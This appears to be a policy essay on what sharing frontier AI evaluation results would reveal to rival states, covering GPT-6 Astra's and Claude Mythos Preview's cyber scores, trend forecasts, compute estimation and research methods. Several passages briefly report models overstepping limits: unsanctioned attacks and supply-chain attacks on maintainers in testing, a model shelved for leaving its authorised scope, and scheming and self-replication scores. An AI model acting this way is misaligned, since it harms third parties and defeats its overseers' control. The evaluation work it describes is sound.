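On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had come to its conclusion about Astra the night before, after a few days of testing. It also promised to work with government agencies on further tests.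 On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary.

OpenAI dropped the hedge on 1 September. OpenAI now said that Astra met the Critical threshold, and described some of the evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks.
- Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. In the course of it the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
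- In assessments led by human experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. In a hardened operating system it went from ordinary user to full control.

A rival's analysts could read all this two days before they could buy the product. They could not reproduce the findings even once the product was on sale, because OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

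OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the same day. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model, added scores on real software and on multi-stage attacks. UK AISI's post on unsanctioned attacks by Astra in simulations followed on 28 September, according to AISI's index of its work. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* had already discussed that evaluation early in the month, alongside figures from OpenAI's own safety tests. Anyone who dated the finding from AISI's post would overstate by about three weeks how long it had stayed private.

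### When the public learned about Claude Mythos Preview

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete alone, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April.

UK AISI published its results the same month. According to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, a type of task no model could complete a year earlier. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but AISI warned against concluding that the model is bad at such attacks.

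METR added the model to its public chart on 8 May, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A 16-hour time horizon means that a model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so it published a lower bound.

METR isn't a government evaluator, so its March result would have reached an official exchange only if METR had first told a government. The result's dates are useful mainly for showing how long a careful test result can wait before publication, in this case between five and ten weeks. For most of the second half of that wait, the public already had Anthropic's announcement and UK AISI's scores.

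### How much notice an exchange could have given

The table below estimates the notice for each case. The dates in the last column are public. The dates in the middle column are guesses, except for OpenAI's conclusion of 6 August and METR's test in March.

| Finding | Earliest plausible date for sharing it | Notice before the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Astra may have reached Critical | night of 6 August | less than a day (7 August) |
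| Astra has reached Critical | 17 August, if government testers had confirmed it by then | 15 days (1 September) |
| UK AISI's results on Astra | 17 August, on the same assumption | about 2½ weeks to early September, or 6 weeks to UK AISI's post (28 September) |
| A model as capable as Mythos Preview exists | some day in March | 1 to 5 weeks (7 April) |
| METR's figure for Mythos Preview | some day in March | 5 to 10 weeks (8 May) |

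The table's figures depend heavily on guesses, because public accounts don't establish when government testers first had Astra or when they had results they would stand behind. If they got the model in late August, the 15 days of notice shrink to almost none. If they had been testing early versions since June, the notice could have been two or three months. Officials also need time to agree on a text and arrange a meeting, which would reduce every figure in the table.

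A rival that received Astra results in the first week of August would have had the most advance notice, but the earliest findings are also the least reliable. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm statement, and then published a card. By the end of September, it had revised the card on three dates, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test.

GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't fit the table. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the model, which it had planned to release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Outsiders then knew the model mainly through the press, with no product to test and no release date by which to expect a system card. Sharing findings gives a rival advance notice only if the information later becomes public, and for a shelved model it may not. A government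 that shared findings on such a model would be revealing the capability level itself, which the rival might otherwise be able to learn only by spying.

### Whether the trend already gives the answer

A rival may not need to be told where the frontier is if it can work it out from the calendar. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every T months. Over a notice period of t months, it grows by a factor of

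```
growth = 2^(t / T)
```

In mid-2026, UK AISI and Anthropic estimated that T, the doubling time for the length of tasks models can complete, was about four months. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of about 1.27 in six weeks (about 1.4 months). If models could complete 16-hour tasks in mid-August, a rival would expect 20-hour tasks by the end of September without any official saying so.

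The forecast is also fairly safe against mistakes about the doubling time, provided the period is short:

| Doubling time | Growth in six weeks | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.38 | 4.0 |
| 4 months | 1.27 | 2.8 |
| 7 months | 1.15 | 1.8 |

If a rival assumed that capability doubled every seven months when it actually doubled every three, it would underestimate the frontier by about a sixth after six weeks and by more than half after six months. This is one reason a few weeks' notice is worth much less than six months' notice.

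Tests aren't precise enough to detect six weeks of ordinary progress. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on The Last Ones, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. AISI has also found that the amount of computing evaluators allow a model changes both its score and how fast the frontier seems to move. A competent rival would therefore learn very little from a finding that a new model is roughly on trend.

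Models don't always follow the trend. UK AISI said in May that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends in cyber capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a later AISI post, describes Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest jumps AISI has seen since it began testing. A model that completes tasks r times as long as the trend predicted has arrived roughly T × log₂(r) months early, where T is the doubling time in months. With a four-month doubling time, a model at twice the expected length is four months early, and a rival who estimated capability from the trend and the date alone would be four months out of date.

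A jump in capability makes each week of advance notice more valuable but doesn't lengthen the notice, because a rival relying on past trends would be out of date only until the public announcement. In March 2026, a foreign analyst with a good trend line would have been wrong about American cyber capability, and a single sentence from an informed official could have corrected the error.

Trend lines also predict poorly when a model will cross a threshold. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, in February 2026. A careful reader could have guessed that a Critical model would follow within a year or so, but could hardly have predicted that it would come in September. The month matters only for some decisions. Knowing it wouldn't make a state that is already rebuilding its port software hurry, but it might hurry one that is planning a large military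 exercise for the autumn.

Governments would not be able to hide jumps in capability for long by sharing only the results that fall on the trend, because the rival would learn to read silence as a sign of a jump.

### How the notice compares with the lag

A few weeks' notice would help a rival's developers only if they were close enough behind to use it. Estimates of how far behind they are vary with the models compared and the tests used.

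UK AISI compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, on short exercises. On long simulated attacks it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. UK AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. UK AISI cautions that the result doesn't show whether open models will soon repeat the jumps in capability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

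Other measures moved in opposite directions during the autumn. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence study of 5 October that put the best Chinese model only 3% behind on LiveBench, a general benchmark. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested a lag of up to nine months and cited an estimate of six to seven months from the research group Epoch AI. The 3% is hard to compare with these estimates because, when most good models score above 80 on a test, a small difference in points can represent many months of progress.

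| Estimate | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own figures | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | about 2 months |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | about 8 months |
| UK AISI, July | leading open-weight models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Center for a New American Security | Chinese AI in general | 3 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware | GLM 5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
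| Tom's Hardware, November | Chinese models after new restrictions | up to 9 months |

Most of these lags are several times longer than the notice an exchange could have given about Astra or Mythos Preview. If a Chinese developer seven months behind had heard about Astra in mid-August rather than on 1 September, it would still have been about seven months behind. Tom's Hardware attributes the gap's recent widening to tighter rules on renting advanced chips and better defences against distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Early news of a test result does not give a laboratory chips or model outputs to train on.

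Models can reach particular milestones sooner than the averages imply. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. UK AISI and CAISI reported that by July four publicly released closed models had done so, and that Kimi K3 had succeeded in one of ten attempts. Moonshot released Kimi K3 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Six weeks is a large part of that interval, but Moonshot could hardly have used the time, since it would have had to begin training Kimi K3 well before any of these results appeared.

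For defenders, UK AISI treats the lag as preparation time, when they can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. A state that fears the United States has no such period, because the United States has the capability from the first day. For that state, 15 days' notice means 15 extra days of patching. This is a real gain, and a sender worried about accidents or criminals might be happy to give it.

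The size of the lag also affects decisions about how fast to develop AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian quotes this in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and asks how large a lead would be enough, but nobody she spoke to in Washington had a clear answer. If Amodei's reasoning governed policy, an honest Chinese finding about an unreleased Chinese model could be very valuable to Washington, since it would show how much the US could slow down. Qian doubts that such numbers drive decisions. Evaluations put Chinese models behind throughout the past year, yet Americans kept saying that China was catching up or even winning. If she is right, another accurate result would have little effect on how fast the US decides to go.

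### Whether knowing that something is possible speeds imitation

Shevlane and colleagues' comparison with the atomic bomb raises the question of how much the news of a success alone helps a rival catch up. The best historical evidence from AI is Ben Cottier's 2022 study of how GPT-3 spread, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. It showed that a much larger language model could do many tasks from a few examples in the prompt, which surprised many people. Cottier used papers and interviews to trace how other organisations came to build similar models. By the end of 2020, DeepMind had trained a larger model, Gopher, but it didn't publish anything about Gopher for another twelve months. Cottier's best guess was that the GPT-3 paper had brought Gopher forward by about six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. Meta's OPT-175B,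 a deliberate replication available to researchers, came almost two years after GPT-3. Cottier concluded that the main obstacles for the slower groups were the cost of computing and the shortage of people who knew how to train such large models.

News of a success can speed up a well-equipped competitor by months, which is more than the roughly six weeks' notice in the Astra case. For groups without the means, knowing that GPT-3 worked was not enough. But the study can't isolate the effect of that knowledge alone, because OpenAI also published a long paper with the model's size, its design and much about its training data. A rival told only that "a model of this kind works" would have had far less to go on. Cottier's six-month estimate also depends on a judgement about what DeepMind would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe.

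In 2020 many laboratories doubted that very large language models were worth the money. Six years later every serious developer is trying to build stronger ones and expects them to become better at hacking, so learning that an American company has succeeded would not change a Chinese laboratory's plans much. The news would matter more if the ability were one that nobody expected, or that most experts thought was decades away, because the laboratory might not be trying for it at all.

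Parallel work can also look like imitation. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in UK AISI's cyber tests within weeks and did slightly better on isolated expert tasks. That was too soon for OpenAI to have built it in response to an announcement in April. The Decoder reports that UK AISI sees these skills as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If that is correct, a competitor that improves its models generally will also gain hacking skills, whether or not anyone has told it they are possible.

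### What official confirmation adds

In *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby* (1975), a federal appeals court considered why a government might care whether it confirms something already in print. The case concerned a book about the CIA by Victor Marchetti, a former officer of the agency, and John Marks, who had worked at the State Department. The CIA demanded that the publisher cut many passages. Marchetti, Marks and the publisher objected, partly because some of the information was already public. The court did not accept that press reports settled the matter. Judge Clement Haynsworth reasoned that readers have some doubt about press reports, because reporters speculate and rely on unnamed sources, but would have less doubt about the same statement from someone whose official position had let him know the truth.

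This reasoning applies well to GPT-6.1 Astra as it stood at the end of September. A Chinese analyst had to decide how far to trust a newspaper report. An American official could have removed much of the doubt by confirming the report, even without adding any detail.

A rival has less reason to doubt a developer's own admission. OpenAI was in a position to know about Astra, and it said the model had reached Critical while delaying parts of its development and limiting what customers could do with it. A company has some motive to exaggerate the power of its product, but it rarely holds the product back to do so. By 3 September a rival could also read OpenAI's launch statement, the system card and the outside tests, so a US official who then repeated that Astra was Critical would have told Beijing almost nothing new.

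An official finding can still be useful when it comes from separate tests. CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, differed from the developer's by six months. Governments can also use private tests and switch off the safeguards. But a rival has to ask why the other government is sharing the finding. Haynsworth had in mind a former insider writing for the public, who had little reason to deceive his readers on his government's behalf. An American negotiator might want Beijing to think American models are stronger than they are, to deter an attack, or weaker, to avoid alarming it. A foreign intelligence service would therefore discount the negotiator's statement.

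Confirmation is worth most to a rival considering an expensive response. In the ports example, a rival that thought the threat 70% likely would pay 20 for repairs whatever an imperfect finding showed. If averting the same loss of 100 instead cost 80, perhaps because it meant taking the ports offline for a season, it would be worthwhile only if the threat were more than 80% likely. The rival at 70% would do nothing and face an expected loss of 70. A finding that is right nine times in ten would raise its estimate to about 95% if positive and lower it to about 21% if negative. The rival would respond only if the finding was positive, and its expected cost would fall to about 60. The same imperfect finding would now be worth about 10. States can often begin cheap precautions based on a press report, but they want to be nearly certain before they do something costly or hard to reverse.

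Between 7 August and 1 September, the public had an honest but hedged statement from OpenAI. A rival reading it might have put the chance that Astra was Critical at 70%. If an American official had said midway through that period that government testers had confirmed Astra was Critical, the rival would have had official support for OpenAI's warning and about two weeks' notice of its final conclusion. Those two weeks could have mattered to a state with an expensive decision to make that month, but for most others the public warning was already reason enough to start patching.

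## What findings reveal about computing power

A rival that learns what a foreign model can do will also want to know what it would need to build a similar one, and much of that is computing power, or compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to build a model, and inference compute is the number it uses to run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, and training compute for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year.

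If training a model took about as many operations as the rival's own largest training run, the rival has enough chips to copy it and lacks only the methods. If it took ten times as many, better methods might not be enough, and the rival's government may decide to spend its money on chips rather than researchers. The US government would like to know how many operations a new Chinese model took to train, because that would help it judge whether American limits on chip exports are working.

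Inference compute determines how often anyone can use a capability. If one attempt to break into a network takes 11 hours on a single chip, an attacker with 10,000 chips can make about 900 attempts an hour. If an attempt takes 11,000 chip-hours, the same attacker can make less than one an hour and threaten only a few targets. Spare chips may also be hard to find. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them.

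### How outsiders estimate compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the usual methods. If the developer's hardware is public, an outsider can multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of top speed the chips really achieve, which is typically 30–50% in large runs. For example, an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second. If a developer runs 100,000 of them for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40%, the total is

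```
10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8×10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26
```

If the model's design is public, it is better to count the operations directly. Processing one token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses, and learning from that token takes about four more, so

```
training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
```

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25.

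Epoch AI grades its estimates of training compute by precision. With 90% confidence, high-precision estimates are within a factor of 3 of the true value, low-precision estimates within a factor of 10, and speculative estimates within a factor of 31. In its list of 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, several Chinese models, including Doubao-pro and Pangu Ultra, have high-precision estimates because their parameters and training data are known. The estimates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are all low-precision or speculative. Beijing would therefore usually learn more from an American finding that revealed training compute than Washington would learn from the equivalent Chinese finding.

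Outsiders know more about how many chips American developers have in total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the fleets of five American developers from financial filings, studies of data centres and the developers' statements about electrical power. OpenAI disclosed that it used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. By Epoch's formula, an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.4 million H100s. Epoch estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.7 million, presumably because newer chips do more computation per watt. It puts Google DeepMind at 1.6 million and Anthropic at 1.2 million.

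The size of a developer's chip fleet sets only a loose upper limit on its training compute. If OpenAI had used every chip for a single 90-day run at 40% utilization, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 operations, ten times the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. But OpenAI spent about half its 2025 compute serving customers. Most of its 2024 compute went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

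Prices and speed are weaker clues. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, it charged 10 to 15 times as much per token as for GPT-4o, and *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, treats this as a probable sign of the model's size. But a price also includes the developer's profit and hardware costs. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes part of that drop to cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and distillation. Speed depends on both the model's size and how many customers share each chip.

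These methods have produced little for the newest closed models. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the model with the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-6 Astra. There appears to be no published estimate of training compute for Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5. A rival could therefore still learn something about the computing power used to train these models.

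### Why a capability score is weak evidence

Epoch has estimated models' training compute from their scores when it had nothing better. It plotted scores against training compute for models where both were known, and used the relationship to estimate compute for the others. When it tested this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a surprisingly small factor of 2.2 on average. But those models were all of a similar age, and Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which use extra inference compute to work through a problem before answering. Most leading models are now reasoning models.

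The method can also be far off for an ordinary model. Epoch AI estimated from scores that training GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations. But Epoch AI also guessed, in a footnote to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4. If each operation cost roughly the same for both models, the score-based estimate was several times too low.

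That article is mainly about GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Developers had found new ways to do post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Epoch estimates that these let a developer cut the initial training about tenfold without losing performance. A foreign analyst who ranked the two models' training compute by their scores would have put them in the wrong order. The analyst might also have concluded that OpenAI was spending less on compute overall, when its budget for research and training probably grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

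Even without a sudden change like that, developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. They don't agree on how much less, and neither do the people who study them. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. If g is the yearly gain, and a new model matches one that a developer built t years earlier with C operations, the new model's implied compute is C / g^t. Suppose the older model took 10^26 operations and is exactly a year old:

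| Yearly efficiency gain | Where the figure comes from | Implied training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | a 2024 study of initial training, 2012–2023 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 6 | central estimate from Epoch and Google DeepMind researchers | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 10 | best guess in an Epoch newsletter | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 16 | models from 2023–2025, median | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 60 | the same models, weighted average | 1.7 × 10^24 |

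The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of twenty, partly because they measure different things. The figure of 3 leaves out post-training. The figures of 16 and 60 come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It measures how quickly later developers match a capability others have already reached, which they can do partly through distillation. The 60 is also sensitive to one outlier in the average, a capability level that showed a gain of about 30,000 times a year. The post forecasts a gain of about 20 times over the next year and says anything from 2 to 200 would be unsurprising.

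The figures in between are hardly more certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 1 to 50, depending on the model family used for calibration. The guess of 10 comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives a range of 2 to 50 and adds that the answer might change from day to day.

The uncertainty grows with the age of the older model. If that model is three months old, a rival who can't choose between 3 and 60 has a range of about twofold, which would be quite useful. After two years the range is four hundredfold. A rival therefore needs a recent model of known training compute to compare with, and it doesn't have one for the American frontier. Grok 4 was 14 months old when Astra came out, which makes the range about thirtyfold. Since Astra is also much more capable than Grok 4, the rival would have to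 guess how much of the improvement came from extra compute.

Scores can distinguish a huge training run from a tiny one, but a rival already knows that OpenAI's runs are huge. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models and found that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The share is that high because the compute behind the top models grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, which outweighed every other factor. A top score is still a poor guide to a particular model's compute, because even among models from a single developer, after allowing for release dates, the more efficient ones got about 41 times as much out of each operation as the less efficient ones.

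A high score may still indicate the minimum compute a developer used. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated roughly the best score developers can get from a given amount of compute in initial training. On four of six benchmarks, that limit stayed fairly stable across model generations, so a score above it suggests that the developer used more than that amount. In mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising, so a rival relying on an old limit would overestimate the compute.

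### Which details would reveal more

Evaluation reports often give the test conditions as well as the score. Token budgets, cost, speed, the number of agents and the effect of a larger budget are all evidence about computing power, though some are stronger evidence than others.

A token budget is the number of tokens the evaluator lets a model use in an attempt. By itself, it shows how much work a task takes but not how much compute, because larger models use more compute per token. Budgets are often public. Anthropic has published them in system cards and METR in some of its reports, and UK AISI has written about how they affect its results.

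Cost per attempt is more sensitive, because a rival can combine it with the token budget to estimate the model's size. Suppose an attempt in a shared report used 10 million tokens and cost the developer $33 in chip time. At $3 per chip-hour, that is 11 chip-hours. A chip running a model might achieve a tenth of its top speed, or 10^14 operations a second, so the attempt would take about 4 × 10^18 operations. At two operations per parameter per token, the model uses about 200 billion parameters for each token. If the developer trained it on 10 to 50 trillion tokens, the training compute was between 1.2 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 operations.

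The guess about chip speed could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, which widens the range of this estimate to about twentyfold, as wide as the range of the estimate from the score. The calculation also leaves out most post-training. But the two estimates go wrong for different reasons, so a rival would learn more from both than from either alone.

ARC Prize, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests, publishes the cost per task alongside its scores. These figures generally reflect what customers pay, and anyone can work them out for a released model from the price list. The developer's own cost is harder to work out, especially for an unreleased model, which has no price.

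Running speed can reveal size too. A chip has to read the parameters in use from its memory to produce each token, so on known hardware a fast model can't be very large. Outsiders already time released models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* describes a September test of how long four models take to start answering as the prompt gets longer. The wait grew with the square of the prompt's length for two versions of GPT-5.6, and almost in proportion to it for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. But outsiders usually have to guess the hardware, and they wouldn't have to if a government report gave both the speed and the chips. Even the number of chips needed to hold the model would limit its possible size. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model that fits on eight of them has at most about 640 billion parameters at one byte each.

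The number of agents working in parallel reveals little about how much compute a developer has. A thousand agents using 11 chip-hours each would need 11,000 chip-hours, which OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have supplied in under half a minute. The number is more useful for judging the capability. If it takes a thousand agents to break into a network, the attack costs a thousand times as much as one agent's work, and a rival may also learn that the developer has found a way to make so many agents cooperate. Evaluators commonly publish the number of attempts, as UK AISI did for Mythos Preview, but of these details, they probably publish the number of agents in each attempt least often.

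A curve of scores against inference compute shows how much a model's capability depends on the compute it uses when answering. Artificial Analysis publishes a simple version for Astra, which scores 43 on its general index at the lowest effort setting and 57 at the highest, and ARC Prize also tests some models at several settings. A rival could compare two models' curves to make a rough guess about their relative training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that a developer can cut inference compute by a factor of 10 by using 10 to 100 times more training compute. So if one model needs ten times the inference compute of another to reach the same score, it may have been trained with 10 to 100 times less compute. The curves would also help the rival judge whether to give its own models more inference compute.

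### What a safety conclusion needs

Someone deciding how worried to be about a model needs to know how many attempts it made and how many succeeded, neither of which reveals anything about compute. They also need a rough idea of the budget, because a failure after a short attempt isn't very reassuring. They should know whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out, but they don't need the full curve of score against budget.

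Cost matters because, as Musheno's ladders suggest, an attack only a state can afford is a different problem from one a teenager can afford. But "within reach of a small criminal group" conveys this almost as well as "$33" and gives a rival much less to calculate with. Similarly, a defender may need to know that an attack takes two hours rather than two weeks, or many agents rather than one, but not the number of tokens per second or the exact number of agents.

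The developer's own costs, the type and number of chips, and the speed in tokens per second are the compute details that a safety finding most clearly does not need. For a released model, leaving out the speed and the customer's price would protect very little, because a rival can measure the speed and look up the price. For an unreleased model, the rival has no other lawful way to get any of these details.

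## What findings reveal about research methods

A rival that can't get more chips could still build a stronger model with the chips it has if it finds better methods. A striking evaluation result might show it which line of research to fund. If the sender also explains how it ran the test, the rival can borrow the techniques or train its own models on the tasks. How much the rival gains depends on what its researchers already know, and Chinese researchers know a great deal.

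### Results that point to a line of research

Most scores don't reveal how the developer achieved them. A recipient told that an unreleased American model took over a mock network in six runs out of ten would know that some combination of size, data and training produced the skill, but would have to guess which. If UK AISI is right that such skills are a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, the best guess is that the developer worked on those general abilities, as Chinese laboratories already do.

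A result is more useful to a rival that can tell which method produced it. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, an early reasoning model. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and that its scores kept rising as it got more of this training and more time to think. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning and published little about the training itself, but every competitor still learned which method to try.

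DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in early 2025. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, says most American companies had not yet publicly matched OpenAI's o1 by then. Mahmood thinks DeepSeek managed it largely by training on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek may also have been working on reasoning before OpenAI announced o1, so the case can't show how much the news alone contributed. Because OpenAI announced the result publicly, an official finding could have added only some advance notice.

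RAND gives an example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers pursue it mainly to check whether models are safe, but a few of their discoveries have inspired changes to models' basic building blocks. The new designs were no safer, but they were more efficient, which helps developers who are short of hardware, including Chinese developers. An evaluation report could contain such a discovery if the evaluators had looked inside a model to find out why it cheated. The recipient would still have to turn the discovery into a better design, and interpretability researchers publish much of their work anyway.

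### Techniques a rival can reuse

Elicitation is easier to put to use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. A model writes one token at a time and can read what it has already written, so working in stages gives it intermediate results to build on. Evaluators use the instruction to find out the most a model can do, and developers have since improved some reasoning models by adding it to their standing instructions.

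A good prompting technique may work on every similar model, including the recipient's, while a score describes only the model tested. The technique also requires no new chips and very little time. Bucknall and colleagues therefore consider elicitation techniques for dangerous tasks particularly sensitive.

Keeping the step-by-step instruction secret would serve no purpose, because everybody in the field has known it for years. The same is true of RAND's example of human-feedback training, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give higher-rated answers. RAND points out that this can teach a model to favour either freedom and equality or Communist Party ideology. Bucknall and colleagues add that it improves performance as well as safety. Human-feedback training was a good example of dual use when it was new, but an American official who explained it in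 2026 would be telling Chinese developers about something they do routinely.

An evaluator's unpublished techniques could be worth more to a rival. Suppose a government laboratory had found a way to keep an agent from losing track of its plan halfway through a 32-step attack. A rival could apply the technique to its own agents within days, for commercial programming as well as hacking. The sender can avoid revealing it by reporting that the agent had tools, a memory and a certain token budget, without explaining how the memory worked. But the recipient would then find it harder to judge whether the evaluators had got the model's best performance.

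### Tests as training targets

RAND's remaining example is a cyber test that can also be used for training. In many such tests, the evaluator hides a piece of text, called a flag, on a server, and a program checks whether the model has found it. The same program can grade practice attempts, so a developer can let its model try each task thousands of times and use reinforcement learning to make the successful approaches more common.

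Bucknall and colleagues describe a milder version of the problem. Even a developer that never trains on the tasks can use a numerical test of a dangerous ability to see whether its changes increase that ability. A hard test may also attract effort simply because developers want a good score. Bucknall and colleagues call this benchmark-chasing and note that it could be useful if the test measured safety.

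A rival can't practise with a score alone; it also needs the tasks and the marking program. Ordinary exercises are easy to find in public collections of known software flaws. Large simulated networks and biology questions written by specialists are harder to replace.

The sender has its own reason to keep good tests private. CAISI used PortBench, its private programming test, to help show that DeepSeek had overrated V4 Pro. If CAISI gave PortBench to Beijing, Chinese developers could train on it, and Washington would lose one of its better checks on their claims. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure testing environments that keep the test data private, which might let two governments use a test together without handing it over. They also think sharing the software that runs evaluations is less risky than sharing the evaluations themselves.

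### What Chinese evaluators already have

The Shanghai AI Laboratory ran part of its July 2025 assessment, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, on Inspect, free software from UK AISI. For each risk, the laboratory set a red line to mark an intolerable threshold and a yellow line as an early warning. A model in the green zone needs only routine monitoring, while one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should stop.

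None of the 18 models crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and some reasoning models were in it for self-replication or for deception and scheming. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory said only that it could not rule out the yellow zone for most models and would need more detailed work to claim more. That statement is more cautious than Knight and Singer's summary of the same results.

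*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the work in February with 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The GPT-5.2 version dates from 11 December and testing ended on 31 January, so the laboratory took at most about seven weeks to test a leading American model.

The main cyber test has 32 mock environments. In 17 of them, the model has to exploit a single known flaw on one server. Seven contain several servers, usually including some secure ones, five require a series of attacks that build on each other, and three have a firewall in front of the target. A model passes if any of five attempts succeeds. This rule is generous, since a model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

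| Model | Developer | Overall score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | Alibaba | 0.190 |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 | ByteDance | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu AI (Z.AI) | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0.161 |

The two leading scores may be too high. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, but their results table credits Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and one Chinese model with one success in three. If the text is right, Claude's score falls to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's to about 0.21, barely above Qwen3-max's.

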